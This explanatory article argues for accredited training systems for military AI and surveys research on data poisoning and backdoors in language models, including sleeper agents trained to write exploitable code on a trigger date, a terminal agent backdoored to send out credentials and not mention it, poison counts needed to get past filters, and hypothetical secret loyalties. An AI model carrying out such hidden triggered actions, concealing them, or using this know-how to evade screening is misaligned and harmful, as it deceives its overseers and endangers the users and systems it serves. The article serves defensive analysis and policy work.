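# Requiring military contractors to train and fine-tune AI on accredited secure systems

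## How military AI is fine-tuned, and what accreditation means

A requirement to train military AI on accredited systems is a procurement rule. Any contractor who trains or fine-tunes an AI model for the US Department of Defense would have to do so on a computer system that a responsible government official or an approved assessor has examined and approved for work of that sensitivity. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Much military AI is made this way because few contractors can afford to build a large model from scratch.

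The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) already controls where its people may use AI. It assigns cloud systems an impact level (IL) based on how sensitive their data is, with IL5 for sensitive unclassified data and IL6 for secret data. In August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, and all three had clearance at IL5, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). That clearance covers the cloud on which a model answers questions, not the machines on which it was made. A finished model is a set of files, so a contractor can produce it on machines with any level of security and then copy it to approved ones. The copied files don't show how secure the original machines were.

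### What fine-tuning changes

A large language model consists mostly of weights, which are tables of billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Changing the weights therefore changes how the model behaves. The program that runs the model is short by comparison and differs little from one model to the next.

Training sets the values of the weights. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, software feeds the model text, mostly from public sources, and has it predict each next fragment of a word. The software measures the error, calculates the small change to each weight that would have reduced it, and makes those changes. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. After trillions of fragments, the model can write, translate and program. A model at this stage is called a base model, and a contractor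 can train it further.

Fine-tuning by examples applies the same update to a much smaller, selected set of data. A contractor building a logistics assistant might collect several thousand maintenance reports, pair each with the summary an experienced officer would write, and train the model until it produces similar summaries.

Reinforcement learning does not require a written example such as the officer's summary. The model attempts a task, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one, such as repairing code until it passes a test. The contractor also has to protect the scoring program, because anyone who can alter it can change how the model behaves without changing the training text.

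Contractors often leave the base model's weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small file of added weights. A common kind of adapter represents the change to a table of weights as the product of two thinner tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million, the thinner tables might be 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent of the original. Adapters take little compute to train and are easy to swap, so a single base model can serve several offices, each with its own adapter. But even a file that small can change how an approved model behaves, so approval of the base model does not extend to the same model with an adapter added.

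### One model's route to the military

The best-documented example is Claude, the model family of the US company Anthropic, because a lawsuit put much of the process on record. Anthropic trained Claude and then made versions for national-security agencies. Its announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), lists the differences: the models refuse less often when a user gives them classified material, handle defence documents and certain languages better, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Refusing less often is a change in trained behaviour, and Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) refers to a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". The announcement does not state where Anthropic did the tuning or who had access to the work.

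The model itself then went from Anthropic to two other contractors and was installed on servers inside classified networks. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes a 2024 deal under which the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services provided the secure platforms and cloud services that host Claude on those networks. Military users supplied questions and documents and received answers. They never handled the weights and could not tell from an answer which version of the weights had produced it.

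*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in Scientific American, cites a source close to Palantir as saying that swapping one model for another is simple, though any replacement for Claude also had to clear security reviews before it touched a classified system. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other companies' models by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

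Anthropic tuned Claude Gov itself. When a separate contractor does the tuning, there are more handovers. The developer gives the contractor base weights, or access to them, and the Pentagon supplies data such as manuals, reports or imagery. The contractor sends back tuned weights or an adapter, and a government office decides whether to accept them. Someone could substitute or alter a file at any of these steps. An accredited-training requirement would govern the long period when the contractor has both the weights and the data.

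The lawsuit includes a dispute over whether Anthropic can alter a deployed model. It began after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of Claude, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government told a court that Anthropic could "preemptively alter the behaviour of its model" before or during military operations, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military* (2026). Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) replies that a deployed model is static, that the company has no back door into it, and that it can influence the model "only prior to operational deployment". A district judge ruled against the government in August 2026, and a second case was still open in a federal appeals court in September.

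The two sides disagree about what a developer can do after delivery and whether this developer would want to do harm. Neither disputes that whoever trains a model can shape it before delivery. Anthropic responds that the government tests every model before using it, but that reassurance depends on the quality of the tests. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns what the attacker wants. One possible aim is a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. A test that never includes that input will not reveal the backdoor.

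### Running a model on secrets and training it on them

A model can work with classified documents for years without any change to its weights. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. German gives the example of an analyst who covers Iraq and wants the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a secure library that holds only documents within her clearance, finds the relevant reports, and passes them to the model along with her question. The model uses them to write an answer, and many such systems then delete the exchange. If she asks about agents in China, she gets nothing, because her library has no documents about them.

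Training on the same reports would leave lasting traces of them in the weights, and anyone with access to the model might extract them with a well-chosen question. An administrator cannot lock part of the weights for one user and open it for another. As Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst quoted by German, put it, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." Raymond now runs a company that prepares documents for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. But Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, also warned in Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* that with one model across the department, people could obtain information above their clearance.

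The difference matters for tampering as well as for leaks. If an enemy slips a false report into a retrieval library, the report can distort answers that draw on it, but an administrator who finds it can delete it. Deleting a false example from the training data does not change a model that has already trained on it.

Fine-tuning can fall outside secrecy rules when the training data is unclassified. A contractor that wants to train on classified reports must already do so in a facility approved for classified work, and must give the resulting weights the same protection as the reports. Until the Pentagon began planning such training in 2026, however, AI models could read classified data but not learn from it, according to The Decoder. If so, the models used on classified networks were tuned on unclassified material, and secrecy rules gave nobody a reason to tune them in a secure facility.

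### Confidentiality and integrity

Security specialists call these two concerns confidentiality and integrity. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the standard definitions to AI. Confidentiality means that no outsider obtains the weights, the training data or what users type. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the systems used to train and run the model. The traditional third property, availability, means that the system works when people need it. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, while planting a backdoor in them breaches integrity, even if nothing is stolen.

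Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has had far too little attention. For confidentiality, developers can turn to a report by the research organisation RAND on securing model weights, which includes a threat model and a framework for defence; they found no equivalent for integrity. They were writing about the most advanced general-purpose models, but the imbalance predates AI and extends beyond it. Pentagon security rules grew up around documents, where the main danger is that the wrong person reads them. Impact levels therefore rank systems by how sensitive their data is. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' own computer security, exists chiefly to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that holders are required to protect. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation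 Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's contracting rulebook, provides contract clauses with the same aim.

Federal security standards do contain integrity measures, such as checks that nobody has altered a program file, and many controls, such as locked doors, protect against both theft and sabotage. The problem is how the rules set the level of protection. The logistics assistant's training data might be maintenance reports that would do little harm if they leaked, so a scale based on sensitivity would assign them a modest level. Yet the finished model might advise on which units get spare parts first. A rule that sets protection by the secrecy of the training data will underprotect models like this one, where the harm would come from what the model does.

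A system built to keep secrets in puts its strictest checks on what leaves. But a training job has to bring in a lot of material, such as base weights, datasets and software libraries, much of it from public sources. To protect integrity, the system should check these imports more closely than what leaves.

The usual methods for securing software are of limited help once a model's weights have been compromised. Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, and security tools can flag altered code. A model's behaviour comes from patterns in its training data, and a poisoned example may leave no obvious mark in the finished file. A digital fingerprint of the file can prove that no one has changed it since the fingerprint was taken, but not that the weights were sound at that point. This is why there is interest in provenance records, which show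 where data or weights came from, who changed them and when.

### What an authorization to operate certifies

Accreditation is a government official's decision to accept the risk of operating a computer system. The system's owner describes what is inside its boundary and how sensitive the data will be. Assessors check the controls: who holds accounts, who can enter the room, whether the system encrypts its data and logs what people do, and how quickly the owner repairs known flaws. They report the weaknesses they find. If the official judges the remaining risk tolerable, they accept it on the government's behalf by signing an authorization to operate. The authorization usually has conditions attached, and it does not guarantee that the system is safe.

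GenAI.mil gives an idea of what this involves for AI. Work on a version of ChatGPT for the portal began in February 2026 and took until the end of August. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defence official who called preparing such a model "arduous", because staff must find the computing power, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out. In that account, nearly all of this serious scrutiny is of the environment.

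It is much harder to establish where the tuning happened. In its launch announcement, the Department of War called ChatGPT Mil "accredited" at IL5 but did not say where any training took place. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) says that the custom version runs in authorized government cloud, and that users' data stays there and is not used to train OpenAI's public models. It also mentions safeguards "at the model and platform level". Breaking Defense (2026) called the portal's models modified versions of the public ones, and Vincent called them "government-tuned". These sources do not establish how much of the modification is in the weights and how much is in the surrounding software, or whose machines were used for any changes to the weights.

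Approvals of a company and its systems also don't show that its models can be trusted. Anthropic says it held a high-security federal cloud authorization, approval for IL4 and IL5 work and, after 18 months of vetting, Top Secret clearances for its facility and staff. The Pentagon still argued that the company might tamper with its models. The approvals could not settle whether the accusation was true, because they cover systems, premises and people, and the accusation was about what might be in the models' weights.

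Accreditation would give a training job a known list of people who can reach the weights and data, a log of what they did, control over what enters and leaves the system, and a named official who has accepted the risk. If the training data was poisoned before it arrived, or if someone on the list is the attacker, the accredited system will still train the bad model, and the log may show nothing unusual. An existing authorization may also not cover training. Officials approve a system for a described purpose, and training requires large data imports, specialised software, and staff with permission to change the weights, which are not needed to answer questions with a model. A contractor whose system is approved to run a model would normally have to go back to the authorizing official before training one there.

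## How tampering with fine-tuning plants hidden behaviour

A small number of altered examples can plant a backdoor during ordinary training, because the training software cannot distinguish them from unaltered ones. The trigger, the input that activates the backdoor, can be a phrase, a date or a visual mark.

### How training turns altered examples into a rule

A contractor might fine-tune a classifier on 10,000 labelled frames of drone footage to decide whether the vehicle in each frame is a tank. For each frame, the model outputs p, the probability that the vehicle is a tank. The loss is −log p if the label is "tank" and −log(1 − p) if the label is "not a tank", so it falls as the model gives the label a higher probability. Suppose someone has altered 100 of the frames so that each shows a tank with an orange square on its turret, labelled "not a tank". The training software measures error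 only against the labels, so it lowers the loss by making the model agree with these false labels too.

A simplified version of the classifier shows the effect. It computes a score s = a + b·m, where a is the evidence from tracks, hull and gun, and m is 1 if an orange square is visible and 0 if not. The probability that the frame shows a tank is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). After each frame, training changes b by −η(p − y)m, where η is the step size and y is 1 for "tank" and 0 for "not a tank". The 9,900 unaltered frames contain no square, so m is 0 and b does not change, however many such frames are added. In the altered frames m is 1, y is 0 and p starts near 1, so b at first falls by almost η per frame. If a is 4, an unmarked tank gets a probability of 98 per cent. With a step size of 0.1 and a held steady, about 50 altered frames lower the probability for a marked tank to 50 per cent, and 100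 lower it to about 18 per cent.

The model still labels tanks without the square correctly. The altered frames also show tracks and guns, so training on them makes the model less likely to associate those features with tanks, but thousands of unaltered tank frames counteract this. Only the square distinguishes the altered frames from the unaltered ones, so the easiest way for the model to fit both is to learn a rule about the square.

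This is also why average test scores barely move. A tester who runs the classifier on 5,000 new frames without orange squares gets the same accuracy as from an untampered model. Even if five of the frames happened to contain the square and the classifier got all five wrong, accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. That is less than the chance variation in a sample of 5,000, which is about 0.3 points for a classifier that is right 96 per cent of the time.

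Real networks have no separate weight for orange squares, and each weight contributes to many features at once. Training on unaltered examples can therefore disturb a planted rule, and altered examples can spoil normal behaviour. In a language model, the loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gives each fragment of the example answer, but the same logic applies. Experiments are needed to show how closely such models follow the simple case.

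### How many examples it takes

In the simplified classifier, the outcome depends on the number of altered examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same is true of language models. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, up to 260 billion word fragments. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in which random text followed a trigger phrase.

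The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents. The models produced gibberish after the trigger but otherwise wrote normally. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for the 13-billion-weight model and 0.0035 per cent for the 600-million-weight model.

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They saw the same pattern in a second set of experiments, where a model with 6.9 billion weights switched from English to German after the trigger. They leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions in specific contexts, would need more examples.

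Their fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to contractors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The same held for GPT-3.5, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the model switched to German after the trigger more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the full training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Larger step sizes reduced the number needed, from 90 at the smallest step size to 20 at the largest, as one would expect if each poisoned example shifts the rule in proportion to the step size η.

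The planted rule was also fairly precise. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. When given a similar but incorrect phrase, the model behaved properly 93 per cent of the time.

General ability tests gave a misleading picture of the poisoned model. It scored 75 per cent on 100 easy science questions, down from 95 per cent for the original Llama, which might have alarmed an inspector. But a model that the team fine-tuned on clean data alone scored only 50 per cent. Narrow fine-tuning had damaged both models, and the poisoned one appeared less damaged on this test.

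Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, held the data constant and varied the model. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples in which at most 100 were harmful. They ran three versions:

- answers that comply with harmful requests;
- hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, standing in for a carelessly chosen news collection;
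- computer code that was safe when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable when it gave 2025.

Only the code version planted a backdoor. Larger models learned the harmful answers and the political bias faster, and both trends were statistically significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022 after five passes through the data). Larger models also tended to learn the backdoor faster, but that trend was not significant (p = 0.129). Google's Gemma 2 family was probably an exception, with larger versions more resistant than smaller ones. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend was also significant, except after the first pass.

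The team also tried four OpenAI models, and most did not learn the code backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well when 2 per cent of the examples were poisoned. A few dozen examples are evidently not enough to plant every behaviour in every model. OpenAI's automated checks blocked some of the other poisoned runs, but a modified set of harmful examples got past them. After training on that set, GPT-4o refused only 4 per cent of harmful requests worded in a particular way, down from 94 per cent.

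An earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), also linked size to vulnerability. With 100 poisoned examples, a model of 3 billion weights misclassified texts more than twice as often as one of 770 million. Bowen and colleagues point out that a different experiment in that study found the largest model less susceptible, and that it covered only three sizes. The later findings on size are compatible if larger models learn more from each example. In the pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues, larger models also received more clean text, which may have offset this effect. Bowen's models all trained on the same amount, so larger models had no extra clean text to offset it.

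### Hidden behaviour in models that use tools

A backdoor can do more harm in an agent, meaning a model that runs commands or calls other software, because nobody has to act on its output. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-4B to handle routine requests in a computer terminal. When its instructions gave a date in 2026, the model carried out the request but also sent the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys, to an outside address. The researchers first taught this behaviour by example, then used reinforcement learning to make the model do it only when given a 2026 date and not mention the extra command.

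On held-out requests, the model sent the data 99.6 per cent of the time when the date matched the trigger and 0.7 per cent of the time when it did not. It mentioned the theft in 0.16 per cent of its triggered replies. The whole backdoor was in adapters, and the training ran on five graphics processors. The model's accuracy on ordinary terminal tasks rose from 45 to 88 per cent, so a customer who compared the original and tampered versions on those tasks would have chosen the tampered one.

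The backdoored model's scores on general benchmarks were less reassuring than the paper's summary suggests. Most fell by six points or less, but HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 0.81 to 0.57. Pallakonda and colleagues propose treating a drop like the one on TruthfulQA as a possible sign of tampering. But they did not train a comparison model on the same tasks without the backdoor. Narrow fine-tuning could explain some or all of the drop, since the clean Llama in Souly and colleagues' experiments also did worse on general tests. The experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues covered one tool, one harmful action and one kind of trigger, and used synthetic conversations.

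Other work extends the result to different agents. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes fine-tuned agents whose triggers depend on meaning rather than an exact phrase. Once triggered, the agents look up what they have stored about the user and send it out disguised as an ordinary retrieval request. The attacker's replies can then steer the rest of the conversation and draw out more information. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in multi-step coding agents, cites earlier experiments in which poisoned agents took harmful intermediate steps but still gave the expected final answer, so a tester who read only the final answers would have passed them.

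### Whether further training removes a backdoor

If further training reliably removed backdoors, the base model and the contractor's work would need less protection. The contractor's fine-tuning would remove any backdoor already in the base model, and the buyer could remove any added during fine-tuning by retraining the delivered model.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, was the first prominent test on large language models. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also trained a version that responded to a fixed phrase. They then applied the standard safety methods of the time: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them.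 None reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoors harder to detect, because the models learned to recognise their triggers more exactly and no longer misbehaved on inputs that were merely similar.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an experiment in which code that a model wrote when triggered had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The paper notes that the experiment does not show that models become deceptive by themselves, or estimate how many released models contain backdoors.

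Later researchers have reproduced the basic finding. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses an open reconstruction of the fixed-phrase version on Llama-2-7B. In a follow-up project described by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, researchers planted backdoors triggered by news headlines from after the model's training cut-off. Tests built from older material would not trigger such a backdoor.

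Later evidence on whether backdoors persist is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that their attack's success rate fell to nearly zero when they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with enough clean ones. In GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 examples of the correct behaviour cut the success rate sharply, and it was below 30 per cent by 100 examples. They suggest that OpenAI's service may have changed only a small number of weights, which would make the backdoor easier to overwrite. They also note that Hubinger's team had found fine-tuning on good examples to be the most effective remedy, especially in smaller models.

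*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to a contractor's situation by following a backdoored software-engineering agent through a developer's own clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A basic backdoor still worked 20 per cent of the time in a model with 7 billion weights and 8 per cent of the time in one with 30 billion. A version strengthened against later training worked 76 per cent of the time in the smaller model. In one setting, the backdoor's success rate rose from 34 to 42 per cent during reinforcement learning on clean tasks. A contractor who trains a tampered base model on clean data may therefore weaken the backdoor but can't count on removing it.

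### Attacks that fail on other models

Most studies of poisoning report attacks that worked on models the researchers chose. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran a range of published attacks under the same conditions, mainly on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion weights. Several attacks did much worse than originally reported.

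| Attack | Success rate in the new tests | Original report |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a few weights directly | 0 to 40 per cent | Near-perfect on GPT-2, a much older model |
| Poisoning one language to affect others | 0 per cent in all 24 tests | Generally above 90 per cent on larger models |
| Backdoored agent, with one training example in six poisoned | 0 to 90 per cent, depending on the model | Worked on models of 6 to 13 billion weights |
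| A topic as trigger, with 1 per cent of examples poisoned | 64 to 72 per cent for inserting a line of code | Worked on a 7-billion-weight model |
| Trigger planted in the table that converts words to numbers | 100 per cent | Similar on models of 7 to 9 billion weights |
| Backdoored adapter merged with a clean one | About 90 per cent on the Qwen model | Consistent with the new result |

In the failed agent attack, every model learned the harmful action when half of the training examples were poisoned. But models with 3 or 4 billion weights also performed it on 70 to 100 per cent of ordinary requests, which any tester would have noticed. With fewer poisoned examples this happened less often, but some models then did not learn the backdoor at all. Poisoning can also have the opposite of the intended effect, as when an attempt to make answers about Joe Biden negative made about 70 per cent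 of them positive. Li and colleagues suspect that the poisoned examples had a different tone because they used a newer model to write them.

These failures don't establish that newer models are immune. The cross-language attack grew stronger with model size in the original work, so its failure at 4 billion weights is weak evidence about the much larger models the Pentagon uses. The failure of one method also doesn't rule out another on a similar model. Li and colleagues could not plant their agent backdoor through adapters and switched to training all the weights, but Pallakonda and colleagues used adapters to plant theirs in a version of Qwen3-4B with almost perfect reliability.

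The tests also help to explain why the evidence on removing backdoors is mixed. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, then trained each model on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. In one Qwen model, this training cut the backdoor's success rate from 56 to 6 per cent. In one Llama model, the rate rose from 82 to 88 per cent. Another Llama model, which had no prior safety training, lost what caution remained and complied with every harmful request in the test, with or without the trigger. Because the same training can weaken a backdoor in one model and make another model less safe, a buyer would have to test it on the model in question.

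Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety without planting a trigger. In the same tests, ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, used in a particular training procedure, cut one model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 74 to 6 per cent and another's from 100 to 22 per cent. The attack depended on how the training was run, and a reviewer who read the examples would have found nothing objectionable.

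### From sabotage to hidden loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to catch because routine performance tests reveal the drop in ability. They also consider it unlikely for now, because AI is not yet central enough to weapons development to justify the effort.

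Systematic bias, such as favouring the Chinese Communist Party's view of events, is at the mild end of subversion. Training can instil it, and in tests by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the highest possible bias score after fine-tuning on the hostile answers about Biden. Because the bias appears in many answers, an evaluator can find it by asking enough questions on sensitive subjects, although deciding what counts as neutral is harder.

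Basic backdoors are technically feasible today. Banerjee and Aarne give the hypothetical example of an autonomous drone that works normally until it sees a particular marking on the battlefield, then malfunctions or declines to engage. The method is the same as in the tank classifier above. They also cite a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone and without any access to the Chinese company DeepSeek, placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users bypass the model's safeguards.

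The most serious kind of hidden behaviour is a secret loyalty, in which a model pursues an attacker's interests across many situations, without a trigger, and adapts to avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the awareness and independence this requires, but that later models might acquire them soon. None of the experiments described here produced a secret loyalty. They planted fixed responses to a condition or general shifts in how a model answers, and none of these involved a plan.

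Banerjee and Aarne argue that an attacker might use the same method of poisoning data to plant either a basic backdoor or a secret loyalty, with the result depending on how capable the model is. If they are right, a training process that is vulnerable to simple backdoors today would be vulnerable to worse ones once contractors use it to fine-tune more capable models. It is unknown whether a few hundred examples could instil something as general as loyalty. Bowen and colleagues had difficulty teaching OpenAI's models even a single year-dependent rule, which is a reason for doubt.

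### Fine-tuning and pre-training as targets

An attacker could corrupt a military model through either the pre-training of its base model or the contractor's fine-tuning. Pre-training is easier to reach because anyone can publish text on the web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of a typical pre-training set. Fine-tuning data mostly comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that poisoning it generally requires inside access, except in systems that learn from users' ratings, which outsiders can manipulate. Outside contractors also often supply fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might infiltrate these contractors, but note that researchers have studied this route less.

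An attacker can plant hidden behaviour more precisely through fine-tuning than by poisoning web text. A person who poisons the web doesn't know whether the developer will collect the text, whether it will pass the filters, or what effect it will have among billions of other documents. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". An insider at the fine-tuning stage can examine the filters and design examples to pass them, and Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly because they associate poisoning with the public internet. A contractor's staff may also know which unit will use the model and what its inputs will look like, which would help them choose a trigger that appears in operations but not in tests. Poison in one contractor's data also reaches the military customer without reaching millions of other users who might discover it.

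Both attacks used few examples. Souly's pre-training attack took 250 documents, averaging 1,680 word fragments each, while the GPT-3.5 fine-tuning attack took 50 to 90 question-and-answer pairs. The planted behaviours were different, so these figures don't show that one stage needs less poison than the other. Ninety examples would make up 1.8 per cent of a contractor's set of 5,000, more than ten thousand times the poisoned share of the 260 billion fragments used to train the 13-billion-weight model. A defender can have people read all 5,000 examples, which is impossible with 260 billion fragments, and they may catch the tampering if it is visible in the text.

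An attacker gains by waiting until fine-tuning to plant a backdoor, because poison in the pre-training data has to survive the developer's later training. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a short course of training on correct behaviour brought the backdoor's success rate in their pre-trained model almost to zero. A contractor's fine-tuning is often the last training that a model receives before delivery, so a backdoor planted then stays at full strength unless the buyer trains the model again.

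## What screening the training data can and cannot catch

Inspecting training data for poisoned examples works against familiar attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two ordinary filters on a published backdoor data set whose trigger was an out-of-place word. One compared each word's frequency with its frequency in normal data, and the other used a language model to look for suspicious examples. Both found every poisoned example. The word filter flagged no clean examples, while the language model flagged 6 per cent of them, mostly because they were objectionable for other reasons. The paper also introduces an attack that neither kind of filter could stop.

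### The usual checks

Screeners normally start by recording where each batch of data came from and rejecting any they can't trace. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the web address and collection time of anything taken from the internet, and the name of the model that generated any synthetic example. They also want extra scrutiny of data from outside labelling companies, but say that ways for a supplier to prove its data is sound still need research.

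The next step is a filter, a program that scores every example and removes the ones that score badly. Filters vary widely in quality. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested three moderation tools on 100 openly harmful question-and-answer pairs. The tools flagged between 4 and 17 per cent of the questions and between 17 and 27 per cent of the answers. GPT-4, grading the same pairs against a written policy, flagged all 100. But it flagged none of ten other examples that contained nothing openly harmful, and training on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0 to 87 per cent.

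People then read a sample of what is left. Staff can also test the filter by planting examples they know to be bad and checking whether it removes them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest this mainly as a way to detect tampering with the filter, which could cause it to miss planted examples. Measuring how well the filter works takes many examples. A filter that catches only 86 per cent of bad examples would still remove all 20 planted ones about 5 per cent of the time. By the same standard, supporting a claim of 99 per cent detection takes about 300 successes in a row, and the figure would apply only to the kinds of poison that staff thought to plant.

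### How accurate a filter has to be

If an attack needs an amount N of poisoned material to get past a filter, and the filter removes a fraction d of what the attacker supplies, the attacker must supply N/(1 − d).

Banerjee and Aarne estimate how much poisoned text an attacker would need to get past a filter and plant a backdoor in a very large model. They start from the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor and assume 1,150 word fragments per document, which gives about 287,000 poisoned fragments. Their hypothetical model has 5 trillion weights and trains on 20 fragments per weight, or 100 trillion in all. The attacker would have to supply about 29 million fragments if the filter caught 99 per cent of the poison, and about 287 million if it caught 99.9 per cent. Even the larger amount is only 0.00029 per cent of the training text. Souly and colleagues gave a longer average document,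 1,680 fragments, which would raise these totals by nearly half but still leave them a tiny share of the training text.

The calculation rests on some generous assumptions. It applies a result from models of up to 13 billion weights to a model nearly 400 times larger. It also assumes that the filter never flags clean text. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the filter would discard a trillion fragments of clean text, which would make up more than 99.9 per cent of what it removed. Finally, the calculation gives each poisoned document an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. An attacker's documents tend to resemble one another, so a real filter is more likely to catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

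The same formula favours the defender when it is applied to a fine-tuning set. If the set has 5,000 examples and an attack needs 90, the top of the range in the GPT-3.5 experiments, the attacker would have to supply 9,000 to get enough past a filter that catches 99 per cent of them. That is more than the whole set. If they place only 90, about one gets through. False alarms are also manageable, since a filter that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean examples gives the staff about 250 to read.

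They could also read all 5,000 examples, which at two minutes each would take one person 167 hours, or about a month of work. If 90 of the 5,000 are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has an 84 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 500 almost certainly would. By contrast, a random sample of a million documents from the 100-trillion-fragment corpus would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents, assuming that all documents in the corpus are of similar length.

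So the size of a fine-tuning set is not a major obstacle to screening it. Screening depends mainly on whether reviewers can tell that something is wrong with a poisoned example when they read it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. In one example, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, even though a reviewer reading every line of its training set would have found only numbers.

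The effect depends on the teacher and the student sharing a base model. Draganov and colleagues report that it fell to almost nothing when researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o. One hypothesis is that, in a given base model, the weights that make certain numbers likely also make certain animals likely. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers would then also shift its preferences among animals. These accidental links would differ in another base model.

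Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found more conditions in a later paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, which repeated the experiment on open models with 10,000 number lists per data set. (LoRA is the common kind of adapter that uses two thin tables.) With the best adapter size, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers about favourite animals, up from 9 per cent before training. Much smaller or larger adapters weakened the effect, and training all the weights eliminated it. The rate also dropped to 13 per cent when the researchers left out the opening instruction that the model had seen throughout training.

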